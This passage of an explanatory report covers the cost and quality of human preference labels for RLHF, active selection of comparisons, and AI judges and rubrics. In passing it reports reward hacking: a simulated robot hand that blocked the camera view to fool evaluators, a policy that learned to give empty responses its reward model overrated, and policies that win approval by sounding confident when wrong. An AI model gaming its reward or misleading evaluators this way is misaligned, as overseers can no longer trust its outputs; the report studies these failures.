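| NVIDIA, HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 | Yes |

More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions contributed to HelpSteer3-Preference. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Each pair in the finished dataset received at least three judgements, for a total of more than 120,000. Lambert calls NVIDIA's HelpSteer series the largest recent public source of human preferences. He says that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them.

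The leading laboratories disclose very little about the human comparisons they use. Chalkidis examined documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Early projects described their labellers and typically reported 50,000 to 200,000 pairs. He found no figures for later versions of Claude and GPT, or for any version of Gemini. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't explain whether or how the developers used human comparisons. Chalkidis suggests several reasons, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention towards reasoning and new abilities, and greater use of synthetic data.

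Outsiders therefore can't tell how many human labels today's best models depend on, or whether their developers wanted more than they could get. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, which suggests these companies considered human labels worth buying.

### Problems that a larger budget can reduce

Casper and colleagues compiled the standard catalogue of problems with human feedback. They call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if solving it fully would require a different approach. The tractable problems include unrepresentative or biased labellers, sabotage, careless mistakes and missing information. The fundamental ones include tasks too difficult for people to judge, responses that mislead them, and the trade-off between the cost and quality of labels.

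Money can ease even a problem that Casper and colleagues call fundamental. They classify the trade-off between cost and quality that way because every budget is finite, but a developer with more money can still buy better labels.

Careless mistakes result partly from how workers are paid. Workers who earn a fixed sum per comparison have a reason to hurry, and some pass the work to a chatbot, which turns human feedback into undeclared AI feedback. Wang's team banned the use of language models, encouraged labellers to check claims online and removed outlying judgements, all of which adds to the price of a comparison.

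Giving evaluators the information they lack can also take more of their time. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to move into the line of sight between the viewer and an object instead of reaching for it. People judging flat images could not tell the difference. A second camera angle would probably have revealed it, but each comparison would have taken longer to view.

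Companies with many users can collect some feedback for free. Nie and colleagues tested five signals, such as whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes or reacted with a thumbs-up. The signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The team used two of them to select training examples and relied on trained labellers for its main reward. Casper and colleagues warn that feedback from product users can be biased or contain deliberate attacks.

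### Disagreement between labellers

Casper and colleagues cite three early projects in which labellers agreed with one another, or with the researchers, on 63% to 77% of comparisons. Random choices would agree half the time. Banerjee and colleagues had two members of their team judge 50 comparisons about helpfulness and 50 about summaries. The two agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons, but with so few comparisons, either figure could be off by more than ten points.

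If each pair has a right answer and labellers make independent mistakes, the noise formula from the previous section gives the number of labels needed for an agreement rate A. Compared with perfect labels, the requirement rises by:

1 / (2A − 1)

The multiplier is 1.9 at 77% agreement and 3.8 at 63%.

Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They calculated it after keeping the three closest judgements for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely. The figure therefore overstates how much labellers agreed before this filtering. Such filtering removes mistakes, but it can also remove questions on which people hold different views.

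Nie and colleagues tested whether paying several people to label each pair is worthwhile. Three labellers judged each pair. The team trained one reward model on a single randomly chosen label per pair and another only on pairs with unanimous labels. Both models predicted about 71% of unanimous choices, up from 67% before training. When the team tested them on single labels, accuracy barely changed from 59%. One label per pair was enough for training, but the team needed several labels per pair to detect the improvement.

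A simple calculation supports the same conclusion. At 63% agreement, each labeller is right about 76% of the time, and a majority of three is right 85% of the time. Using majority labels cuts the number of pairs needed by a little under half, but each pair costs three times as much to label. Nie and colleagues caution that their result concerns how engaging a response is, and that questions of fact may need stricter agreement.

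### Scarce experts and slow rounds

Higher pay can attract more experts only until everyone with the necessary knowledge has been recruited. Suppose 200 people can judge questions in a narrow field, each offers two hours a week, and a comparison takes half an hour. They would produce 800 comparisons a week and need almost two and a half years to produce 100,000. Higher pay might persuade them to work longer hours, but training new experts takes years.

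Collecting comparisons in rounds also limits how much time a developer can save by spending more. Hiring more people shortens a round, but the next round can't begin until the developer has updated the policy using the last round's comparisons and generated new responses. A developer that runs six-week contracts back to back completes at most eight or nine rounds a year. Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 show that an established workforce can deliver much faster. The limit therefore depends on how the developer organises the work as well as on how much it spends.

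### Responses that people cannot judge

Collecting more labels helps least when annotators share the same blind spot. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had unlimited time to check model-written summaries and still missed over half of the critical errors. Another study found that people overlooked security flaws introduced by AI coding assistants. Optimisation makes this worse because a policy trained to win human approval can do so by sounding confident when it is wrong.

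Suppose each labeller has a 40% chance of noticing an error, independently of the others. A majority of three labellers will notice it only 35% of the time, and a majority of nine only 27%. If they discuss the example and anyone who notices the error can convince the others, three labellers will catch it 78% of the time. Paying for discussion could therefore help where paying for more votes would make the error less likely to be caught. Discussion would not help with an error that none of them can recognise.

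### Where "infeasible" is accurate

The strongest evidence against a general shortage is the size of the market. Mercor's website says that it pays out more than $4 million a day, double the figure Fortune reported in January. At $90 an hour, that buys about 44,000 hours of expert work a day, close to the 50,000 hours needed for a million three-minute comparisons. Much of this work involves longer tasks, such as grading financial memos against detailed criteria, so the hours do not convert directly into comparisons, but they still show that AI developers can pay for human judgement on this scale. As another sign of demand, Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that the evaluation company Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell preference tests to businesses.

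At 2026 prices, the 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would cost between $1.8 million and $14 million, which a large developer can afford. Meeting a robustness target can cost much more. Showing that a policy fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 responses requires 300,000 checks with no failures, which would cost $390,000 to $3 million. Repeating the checks for 15 versions would cost $6 million to $45 million, and a target of 1 in a million would multiply these costs by ten. If the exponential law proposed by Aouad and colleagues holds, allowing the policy five more units of KL divergence would raise the cost of a dataset from $1.3 million to about $190 million.

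Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) go further in *RLHF Deciphered* and call the amount of feedback needed to train an accurate reward model impractical. They argue that human labels cover only a tiny share of possible prompts and responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens, so no budget could pay for labels on more than a trace of them. Like the trilemma in the previous section, this argument establishes a shortage only if reward models generalise poorly.

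Small teams reach their limits much sooner. A $500,000 contract may exceed a university group's whole budget, and the group may also lack the training pipeline to use the data well. Lambert notes that many new RLHF projects skip human data and start with ready-made reward models or labels from a language model, which cost less than a cent each.

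## Choosing which comparisons people should label

A reward model learns much more from some labels than from others. If it already predicts a choice with 99% confidence, it learns almost nothing when a person confirms the prediction. In active learning, the learner chooses which comparisons people label, so that a fixed labelling budget yields more information. In the most successful experiment so far, a policy trained on fewer than 20,000 labels matched one trained on 200,000. In other experiments, chosen comparisons worked no better than random ones.

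### The labelling loop

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe active learning for language models as a loop of five steps:

1. The policy, or a pool of different models, writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores every response and estimates how uncertain each score is.
3. A selection rule rates the possible pairs of responses and picks the best one.
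4. An annotator decides which response in that pair is better.
5. The reward model trains on the new labels, which changes its scores and uncertainties for the next batch of prompts.

Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 possible pairs, and the annotator sees only one of those pairs. The method uses extra computing to generate and score responses so that people have to make fewer judgements.

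### Estimating what the reward model doesn't know

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that people prefer response A because people are evenly split, or because its training data contained nothing similar. More labels would improve the prediction only in the second case. Epistemic uncertainty measures only the uncertainty from missing knowledge, so it is a better guide to which comparisons need labelling than the predicted probability.

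The usual way to estimate it is an ensemble, a group of reward models that start from different random weights and train on the same comparisons. To save computing, the members often share one language model and differ only in a small scoring head. Where the members disagree, the data have not settled the answer. For K members that give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, the combined score and its uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation:

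r̄ = (1/K) × Σ r_k

u = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

The range from r̄ − βu to r̄ + βu then serves as a confidence interval, with β setting its width. The Bradley-Terry rule depends only on score gaps, so two members can make identical predictions even if one scores everything five points higher. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, recommends a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred on zero. Without it, harmless offsets would add to u as if they were disagreement.

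### Rules for picking a pair

The most direct rule picks the pair on which the members' predictions vary most:

value = variance over k of P_k(A beats B)

If all 100 members of an ensemble give A a 50% chance of being preferred to B, the variance of their predictions is zero. For another pair, half of the members predict 10% and half predict 90%. The average is again 50%, but the variance is 0.16, so the rule sends this pair for labelling.

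D-optimal design comes from the statistics of experiments and needs no ensemble. It treats the score as a weighted sum of features and tries to shrink the whole range of plausible weights. Let z be the difference between the features of the two responses and p the predicted chance that A wins. The information collected so far is a matrix:

H = Σ p(1 − p) × z zᵀ, summed over the labelled pairs

The rule picks the pair that increases the determinant of H the most, which is the pair with the largest value of:

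p(1 − p) × zᵀ H⁻¹ z

Suppose responses have two features, length and humour. People have labelled 100 evenly matched pairs that differ by one unit in length and four that differ by one unit in humour. Labelling another length pair would raise the determinant by 1%, while labelling another humour pair would raise it by 25%. The rule therefore favours pairs that differ in features with few labelled comparisons.

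Other rules look for a large gap in quality. Melikidze and colleagues propose DeltaUCB, which picks the pair with the largest plausible lead:

value = σ(upper bound of A − lower bound of B)

They also propose a randomised version, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS). It draws a random score for each response from within its confidence interval and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest.

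These rules can choose different pairs. Suppose A scores 3 ± 0.5, B scores −1 ± 0.5 and C scores 0 ± 2. DeltaUCB picks A and C, because A could lead C by as much as 5.5 points. A rule that picks the pair with the widest range of predicted preferences chooses C and B, since C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 18% to 97%. Labelling A against C probably gives a clean example of good and bad writing, while labelling C against B gives the reward model more information about C.

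### A tenfold saving with simulated labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts in batches of 64. The current policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small scoring heads predicted the outcome of every pair, and the pair whose predictions had the highest variance went to the annotator. The team updated both the reward model and the policy after every batch.

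Each head in this ensemble sums the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that is trained. The fixed networks keep the heads' predictions different on unfamiliar responses until training on labels brings them closer. Together, the heads add well under 5% to the model's parameter count.

One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label could show little more than a preference in wording. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", where a label shows which answer is right.

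After fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy beat the starting model as often as a policy trained offline on 200,000. At the prices in the previous section, labelling another 180,000 comparisons would cost between $234,000 and $1.8 million.

The labels in this experiment, however, came from a reward model rather than people. The model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses, converted the gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry rule and used that probability to draw a choice at random. The same model then calculated the win rates on 1,000 new prompts. The result therefore shows how quickly a policy can learn to produce responses that this model scores highly. If the model overrates some kind of response, a policy that learned to produce it would appear to improve.

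Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that the simulated preferences would be complex, which they argue makes the results more likely to carry over to people. But the simulator's choices follow exactly the rule that the reward model assumes. Real labellers get tired, misread responses and disagree with one another, and the experiment did not test how well the ensemble works under those conditions.

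### How much of the gain comes from selection

The tenfold figure compares two methods that differ in more than how they choose pairs. Asghari and colleagues tested two intermediate methods as well:

| Method | Source of the responses | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | Latest retrained policy | Random | Retraining after every 25,600 labels |
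| Online | Current policy | Random pair from 16 responses | After every 64 labels |
| Online with selection | Current policy | Highest variance among 16 responses | After every 64 labels |

The last two rows almost completely isolate the effect of selection. Asghari and colleagues report that online updating and selection each brought large gains. They plot the four learning curves but do not state how much of the tenfold saving came from online updating and how much from selection.

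The online methods also have advantages unrelated to which pairs the annotator sees. They train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, whereas the offline method uses random pairs. They also add a small positive constant to every training signal. Without it, the online policy improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply.

A developer who collects fresh comparisons as the policy improves already gets part of the gain, so adding selection should reduce the number of labels needed by less than a factor of ten. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier research on active selection, which used a narrower range of prompts, reduced it by a factor of two to five.

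### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected with their method would match a billion offline labels. They fitted the following curve to each method's win rate after n labels, with a and b as free parameters:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

The experiment stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the active method's curve by a factor of five and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

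A small error in the fit would change the estimated gain considerably. On these curves, the number of offline labels needed to match n active ones grows as a power of n. It rises from 200,000 at n = 20,000 to a billion at n = 1 million, which implies a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, a million active labels would match about 230 million offline ones, a 230-fold gain. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levels off earlier, no number of offline labels would match the active method, and the ratio would be meaningless.

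### When random choice does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) also took their comparisons from the current policy, but found that actively selecting which ones to label had no consistent benefit over selecting them at random. They trained four models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction-following. Their judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to GPT-5. Both selection methods received the same number of labels, and they ran each experiment three times.

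One selection rule has two stages. It first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those on which the policy's responses are least predictable. It then picks the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the score that DPO derives from the policy's probabilities.

With GPT-5 as annotator and evaluator, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version in 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on selected pairs. In the harmlessness test with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model won 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with selected ones. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and judge. In several of the other ten, the difference was tiny or varied widely between runs.

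Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy also took 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time matters much less when people supply the labels than when a model supplies them for less than a cent each. At an assumed $4 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds would cost about 19 cents even if they produced only one label, compared with $1.30 to $10 for the human judgement.

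The clearest benefit of selection was some protection against collapse. Oh and colleagues tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to see whether training damaged the models' general abilities. In the harmlessness test, Gemma-2B trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points with Beaver, a reward model specialised in safety, and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. When it was trained on selected pairs, its accuracy barely changed.

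This protection was unreliable. In the instruction-following test with Skywork, a stronger reward model, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points using selected pairs and gained 1.1 using random ones. Results within each setting varied so much that one collapsed run out of three could explain most of these averages.

Win rates alone would not have revealed the damage. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, while the win rate rose above 70%. The reward model had come to score empty responses higher than the starting model's answers, and the policy learned to produce them.

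Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and neither of its stages measures epistemic uncertainty. A request for a poem has high entropy because there are many ways to write one, whether or not the policy has learned what people like. A large implicit gap means the policy already predicts with high confidence which response will win. The results are good evidence against this rule with DPO, but they provide little evidence about ensembles.

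### Ensembles that agree too much

An older paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), tested three rules for choosing which comparisons to label, including ensemble variance. It used a reward model with 417 million parameters and about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each rule, the program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random, picked the one the rule ranked highest and revealed its human label, until it had 4,096 labels. Again, no rule did significantly better than random choice.

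To find out why, they trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as a simulated annotator, so that they knew the true probability of every choice. They then checked whether the ensemble disagreed most where it was most wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

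Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Christiano's team had used a comparable method in 2017 and saved labels on about three-quarters of its robotics and Atari tasks, but its networks learned from scratch. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but it also gives every member the same initial representation of language. Gleave and Irving thought that an ensemble of thousands might be diverse enough and suggested ways to approximate one with less computation. The Google DeepMind experiment moved toward this by using 100 heads with fixed random parts.

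More recent evidence suggests that the starting model matters more than the method. *RewardUQ* tested two kinds of ensemble and two alternatives on language models with up to 32 billion parameters, and none was consistently best. Methods that left the language model unchanged and trained only the scoring layers did much better when that model had already been trained to score responses. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

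The specialised starting models in that comparison had trained on about 26 million preference pairs. A developer entering a new field may have nothing similar, so the uncertainty estimates are likely to be worst in the fields with the fewest labels.

### Large gaps and near-ties

Melikidze and colleagues compared selection rules on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A pool of 30 models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, wrote the responses. A large Qwen model, acting as the annotator, scored each response from 1 to 5. The team then used each resulting dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the average scores of the responses in the selected pairs and the gains over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

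| Selection rule | Chosen response | Rejected response | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be best | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Large gap, DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large gap, DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

A large gap in quality between the two responses mattered most for training the policy. Rules designed to find the best response paired two excellent answers, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. The rule based on uncertainty mostly selected responses from older, smaller models, because their quality was erratic. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the large-gap rules produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs.

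The benefit for reward models is much less certain. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without selection, roughly a third fewer. Across five random seeds for selection, the average reward model gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random pairs. The policy gains were more robust, at 0.114 and 0.101 respectively.

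The policy results also depended on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs performed very well once there were enough of them. The label counts also leave out some earlier data, because the ensemble that guided selection was built on one of the reward models trained on 26 million pairs.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for the opposite choice, pairs that are nearly tied. Their goal is a reward model that orders every pair in a fixed pool correctly. Suppose it estimates A's lead at 3 ± 1 in one pair and 0.1 ± 0.5 in another. The first estimate is less precise, but A clearly wins. The second could still go either way. Zhao and Jun therefore rate each pair by:

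value = width of the uncertainty − |estimated gap|

Here the width is the number after the ± sign, so the values are −2 and 0.4, and the near-tie goes for labelling.

The new rule can provably save many labels in a simple case with d unrelated features, where one has a very small true effect ε and the rest have large ones. G-optimal design, a relative of D-optimal design that targets the least precise prediction, spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² of them. The new rule stops testing a feature once the direction of its effect is clear, and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms, though few real datasets are likely to have this structure.

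Zhao and Jun also tested the rule on Anthropic's public human comparisons, training only the final layer of a reward model on features from a small Gemma model. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons it selected predicted people's choices more accurately than those trained on comparisons selected at random or by four other rules. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved slowly, while picking the closest pairs started slowly and caught up later. The new rule's reward models also chose better responses in best-of-8 sampling, as scored by two larger reward models, although some differences were within the margin of error.

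The two recommendations suit different purposes. Near-ties help a reward model learn the boundary between better and worse responses. Pairs with large gaps give a model trained with DPO clear examples to imitate and avoid. A developer who trains an explicit reward model and then optimises against it has more reason to follow Zhao and Jun, provided people can judge close pairs reliably.

### Why the studies disagree

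Much of the conflict comes from the use of different baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training on the starting model's responses. Oh and colleagues instead compared against randomly chosen pairs of fresh responses from the current policy. They suggest that these pairs are already so informative that selecting among them adds little.

That explanation can't be complete, because the Google DeepMind team also found a gain from selection when both methods used fresh responses. The team used an ensemble to measure disagreement about the reward and trained its policy with an explicit reward model. Oh and colleagues did neither. Gleave and Irving used an ensemble, but its estimates were poor and they could choose only among existing pairs, which they warned might understate the benefit.

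*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) found in simulations that three established rules for choosing comparisons sometimes did worse than random sampling, while a rule designed to reduce the variance of the final estimate often did substantially better.

Active selection has been tested least with human labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) developed its method on simulated control tasks with artificial, error-free labels, where active selection often helped. With labels from crowdworkers, none of the tested methods did better with active selection than with random choice. Zhao and Jun's gains on human data are the main evidence that active selection can help with human labels. None of these language-model studies had people label new pairs as the algorithm chose them, so the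 saving in a real labelling project is still unknown. On present evidence, collecting fresh comparisons is the safer investment, and active selection is worth testing against random choice before a developer relies on it.

### Errors that selection cannot find

Even a good selection rule can miss a mistake that the whole ensemble shares. Suppose all 100 members give a response with an invented citation a 95% chance of beating another response, when people who checked the citation would almost always reject it. The variance is zero, so the rule will choose any pair on which the members differ before this one. Active learning is worse than random choice for this kind of error, because a random pair from 16 responses would include the flawed one an eighth of the time.

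Ensemble members are likely to share mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models lack diversity when their base models learned from the same pretraining data. Training them on separate sets of comparisons doesn't remove this similarity. To catch these mistakes, developers can reserve part of the budget for random pairs, or for the responses that the reward model scores highest, though this is somewhat less efficient.

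Selection also can't show people a failure that no candidate contains. If one response in 10,000 has a certain flaw, 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each will produce about 32 examples. A perfect selection rule would send all 32 to labellers, while random pairs would include about four. Choosing two responses from 16 can therefore make a rare flaw at most eight times as common in the labelled data as random selection would. Generating 1,000 responses per prompt would raise the limit to 500 times, but would take far more computing. And if every response to a prompt has the same flaw, no comparison between them will reveal it.

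The range of candidates also matters for ordinary quality differences. When Melikidze and colleagues cut their pool from 30 models to the 15 largest, the resulting policy was substantially worse. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models did about as well as all 30.

### Noise and waiting

Some rules for choosing comparisons pick the pairs that people find hardest to judge, and choosing a pair doesn't make people's judgement of it more reliable. Gleave and Irving tested a rule that selects the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. They suspected that many of these pairs were close to 50% because people disagreed about them, so each label carried little information.

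If labellers are right on 75% of ordinary pairs but only 60% of near-ties, the noise formula from earlier in the report implies that a near-tie is worth choosing only when it would be more than six times as informative as an ordinary pair if every label were correct.

Frequent updates also add delay, because each round needs the labels from the one before. At 64 labels per batch, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds. With 64 labellers on call and three minutes per comparison, the judgements themselves would take about 16 hours. With weekly deliveries, such as those Meta received for Llama 2, the same rounds would take six years. A developer can use larger batches, but the rule then selects more pairs between updates, and many of them may provide the same information.

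Waiting matters less when experts are so scarce that their labels arrive slowly anyway. The 200 specialists in the previous section's example produce 800 comparisons a week, enough to update the models about 12 times. They would need almost five years to label 200,000 comparisons, or 25 weeks if the tenfold saving held for their field.

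## Having a model label the comparisons

A language model could label the 200,000 comparisons in the last example for under $2,000. In AI feedback, a model called the judge chooses between two responses to a prompt, and developers train the reward model on its choices. The value of these labels depends on how often the judge agrees with the people it replaces, and on whether its mistakes follow a pattern.

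### From prompts to a reward model

Developers vary the details, but the full procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the prompts, either from users' questions or from a model that writes new ones based on examples.
2. Sample two or more responses to each prompt, preferably from the current policy.
3. Write the criteria that the judge should apply.
4. Show the judge each pair in both orders.
5. Repeat the queries and count the votes.
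6. Drop pairs on which the votes are close to even.
7. Train the reward model on the remaining pairs, with the same loss as for human labels.

The first two steps use only computing time, so developers can afford new comparisons after every update to the policy. One AI label for each of 50,000 pairs costs under $500, compared with $65,000 to $500,000 for human labels. Writing the criteria takes skilled human work, but only once. The judge applies the same text to every pair, so a badly worded criterion can distort the whole dataset.

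Showing both orders doubles the number of queries. With 16 votes in each order, a pair costs up to 32 cents, a quarter of the price of the cheapest human label. The swap matters because judges are sensitive to position. In *TASTE*, a test of judgement about research proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that reversing the order changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Suppose a judge would prefer A with 60% probability if order had no effect, and coming first adds 12 points to either response's probability. The judge then prefers A with 72% probability when A comes first and 48% when it comes second, so a single query would tend to favour whichever response came first. Averaging the two orders recovers the 60%. But averaging doesn't fully make up for a poor judge. In *TASTE*, models that were more sensitive to order also matched the experts less often, even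 after averaging.

Dropping close votes removes labels that are little better than chance. It also removes some of the near-ties that Zhao and Jun found most useful for training a reward model, and leaves a dataset of easier pairs.

### A judge prompt and 32 votes

A judge prompt usually contains the user's prompt, the two responses marked A and B, the criteria, and instructions for reaching a choice. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained a judge to work in four stages, which also make a good outline for the instructions:

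1. List the concrete differences between the responses, with quotations from both. Mark a difference as material if it affects accuracy, reasoning or an explicit request. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them.
2. Turn the material differences into criteria that don't reveal which response is better.
3. Compare the responses under each criterion and record A, B or a tie.
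4. Weigh these results by how serious each failing is, then answer A or B.

Suppose a developer sends such a prompt to the judge 32 times. A gets 13 of 16 votes when it comes first and 10 of 16 when it comes second, for a total of 23 votes, or 72%. If the developer keeps only pairs where one response gets at least 22 votes, this pair stays in the dataset as a win for A. A judge that chose at random would reach that threshold on only 5% of pairs. A judge that always chose the first response would split its votes 16–16, and the developer would drop every pair.

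The developer can also train on the vote share itself:

loss = −0.72 × log P(A beats B) − 0.28 × log P(B beats A)

This loss is lowest at a score gap of 0.94, whereas training on a plain win for A keeps widening the gap. But the 72% measures how consistently the judge picks A, which may differ from the share of people who would. A judge could vote 32–0 on a pair that divides people evenly.

Early judges could split a preference between two responses with a single query. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes developers ending the prompt with "The answer is:" and comparing the model's probabilities for A and B. Judges now more commonly explain their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning usually settles the choice, so developers have to sample it several times to see how much the verdict varies.

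### From Constitutional AI to public datasets

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF, and the company uses the method for its Claude models. People write a constitution, a list of principles for good answers. A model answers prompts, criticises its answers against these principles and revises them, and developers fine-tune it on the revised answers. Next, a model compares two responses using some of the principles and picks the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices, then run reinforcement learning as usual. Anthropic called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

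Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that policies trained with AI feedback performed about as well as those trained with human feedback on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They also tested direct RLAIF, which skips the reward model and has the judge score responses during reinforcement learning. It did better than standard RLAIF and avoids relying on a reward model that can become outdated as the policy changes, but it needs a judge query for every response. For 100,000 prompts with 16 responses each, that is 1.6 million queries, which costs $16,000 at a cent each.

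UltraFeedback, also from 2023, was the first prominent synthetic preference dataset, and it helped make DPO popular. Lambert says that models became reliable judges when GPT-4 arrived that year, and that models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 weren't good enough to generate or supervise training data. He also notes that the early studies used narrow tests, mostly of chat. Ordinary people and language models can both judge a chat answer fairly well, so equal results from the two on chat are weak evidence about specialised work.

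### Judges that reason before they choose

Many recent judges are generative reward models, which write an analysis of both responses before choosing one. The most useful form of analysis depends on the task. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason broadly or deeply. A judge that reasons broadly compares the responses on many criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. A judge that reasons deeply first solves the problem, then checks the responses against its solution. The table shows accuracy after the first stage of training.

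| Judge | Subjective preference | Objective correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured reasoning | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Broad reasoning | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Deep reasoning | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| Both, matched to the task | 70.0% | 73.5% |

Reinforcement learning then raised the combined judge to 72.6% on preference and 78.7% on correctness. Across five standard benchmarks it averaged 79.4%, compared with 76.5% for a conventional reward model of similar size. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 87.2%. This supports Lambert's view that developers rarely need to train their own judge, because the leading models are already trained extensively for the task. He makes an exception for work that depends on private information.

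Telling a judge to look for material differences can help it ignore style. The larger *RIGHTDIFF* judge scored 82.6% on a set of difficult chat comparisons, against 76.1% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. On easy chat comparisons, it scored lower than GPT-4o, at 89.4% against 96.1%.

A written analysis doesn't prove that the judge based its choice on the reasons given. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts on individual criteria with reference verdicts that another model had extracted from human comments. Training that rewarded only the final choice (and correct formatting) apparently made the judge better at choosing but worse at explaining its choices. The accuracy of its choices rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, while the accuracy of its criterion verdicts fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

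The team then trained a separate model to compare responses on one criterion at a time, without seeing the judge's final choice, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with that model. This, together with guidance from reference rubrics, raised accuracy to 76.7% for final choices and 65.8% for criterion verdicts. About a third of the criterion verdicts were still wrong, so someone who audits AI labels by reading the explanations could easily be misled.

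All three judges also learned partly from human comparisons, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. *RIGHTDIFF* discarded generated analyses whose final choice disagreed with the existing label. A judge trained this way on tens of thousands of human judgements can label millions of new pairs, but people still have to make the original judgements.

### Rubrics for individual prompts

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. In an example that Lambert reproduces, a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Five of the rubric's ten items are hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts and taking each from a different culture and period. The others are broader principles, such as clear organisation. The judge checks each item, and the result can be used as a reward or to rank two responses.

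Some rubrics for science questions give useful content a weight of 1 to 5 and subtract 1 or 2 points for common mistakes. Suppose one answer satisfies the items worth 5 and 4 points, misses an item worth 3, and makes a mistake with a 2-point penalty. It scores 7. A second answer satisfies the items worth 5 and 3 and avoids the mistake, so it scores 8 and is labelled the better answer. If the penalty were only 1 point, the two would tie. The label therefore depends on both the weights and the judge's accuracy.

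Developers turned to rubrics in late 2024 and 2025 to extend reinforcement learning to prompts without a checkable answer. Lambert reports meaningful gains in areas such as scientific reasoning and factuality. A model usually writes a new rubric for each prompt, which adds to the cost, so developers often start from a general rubric for the field.

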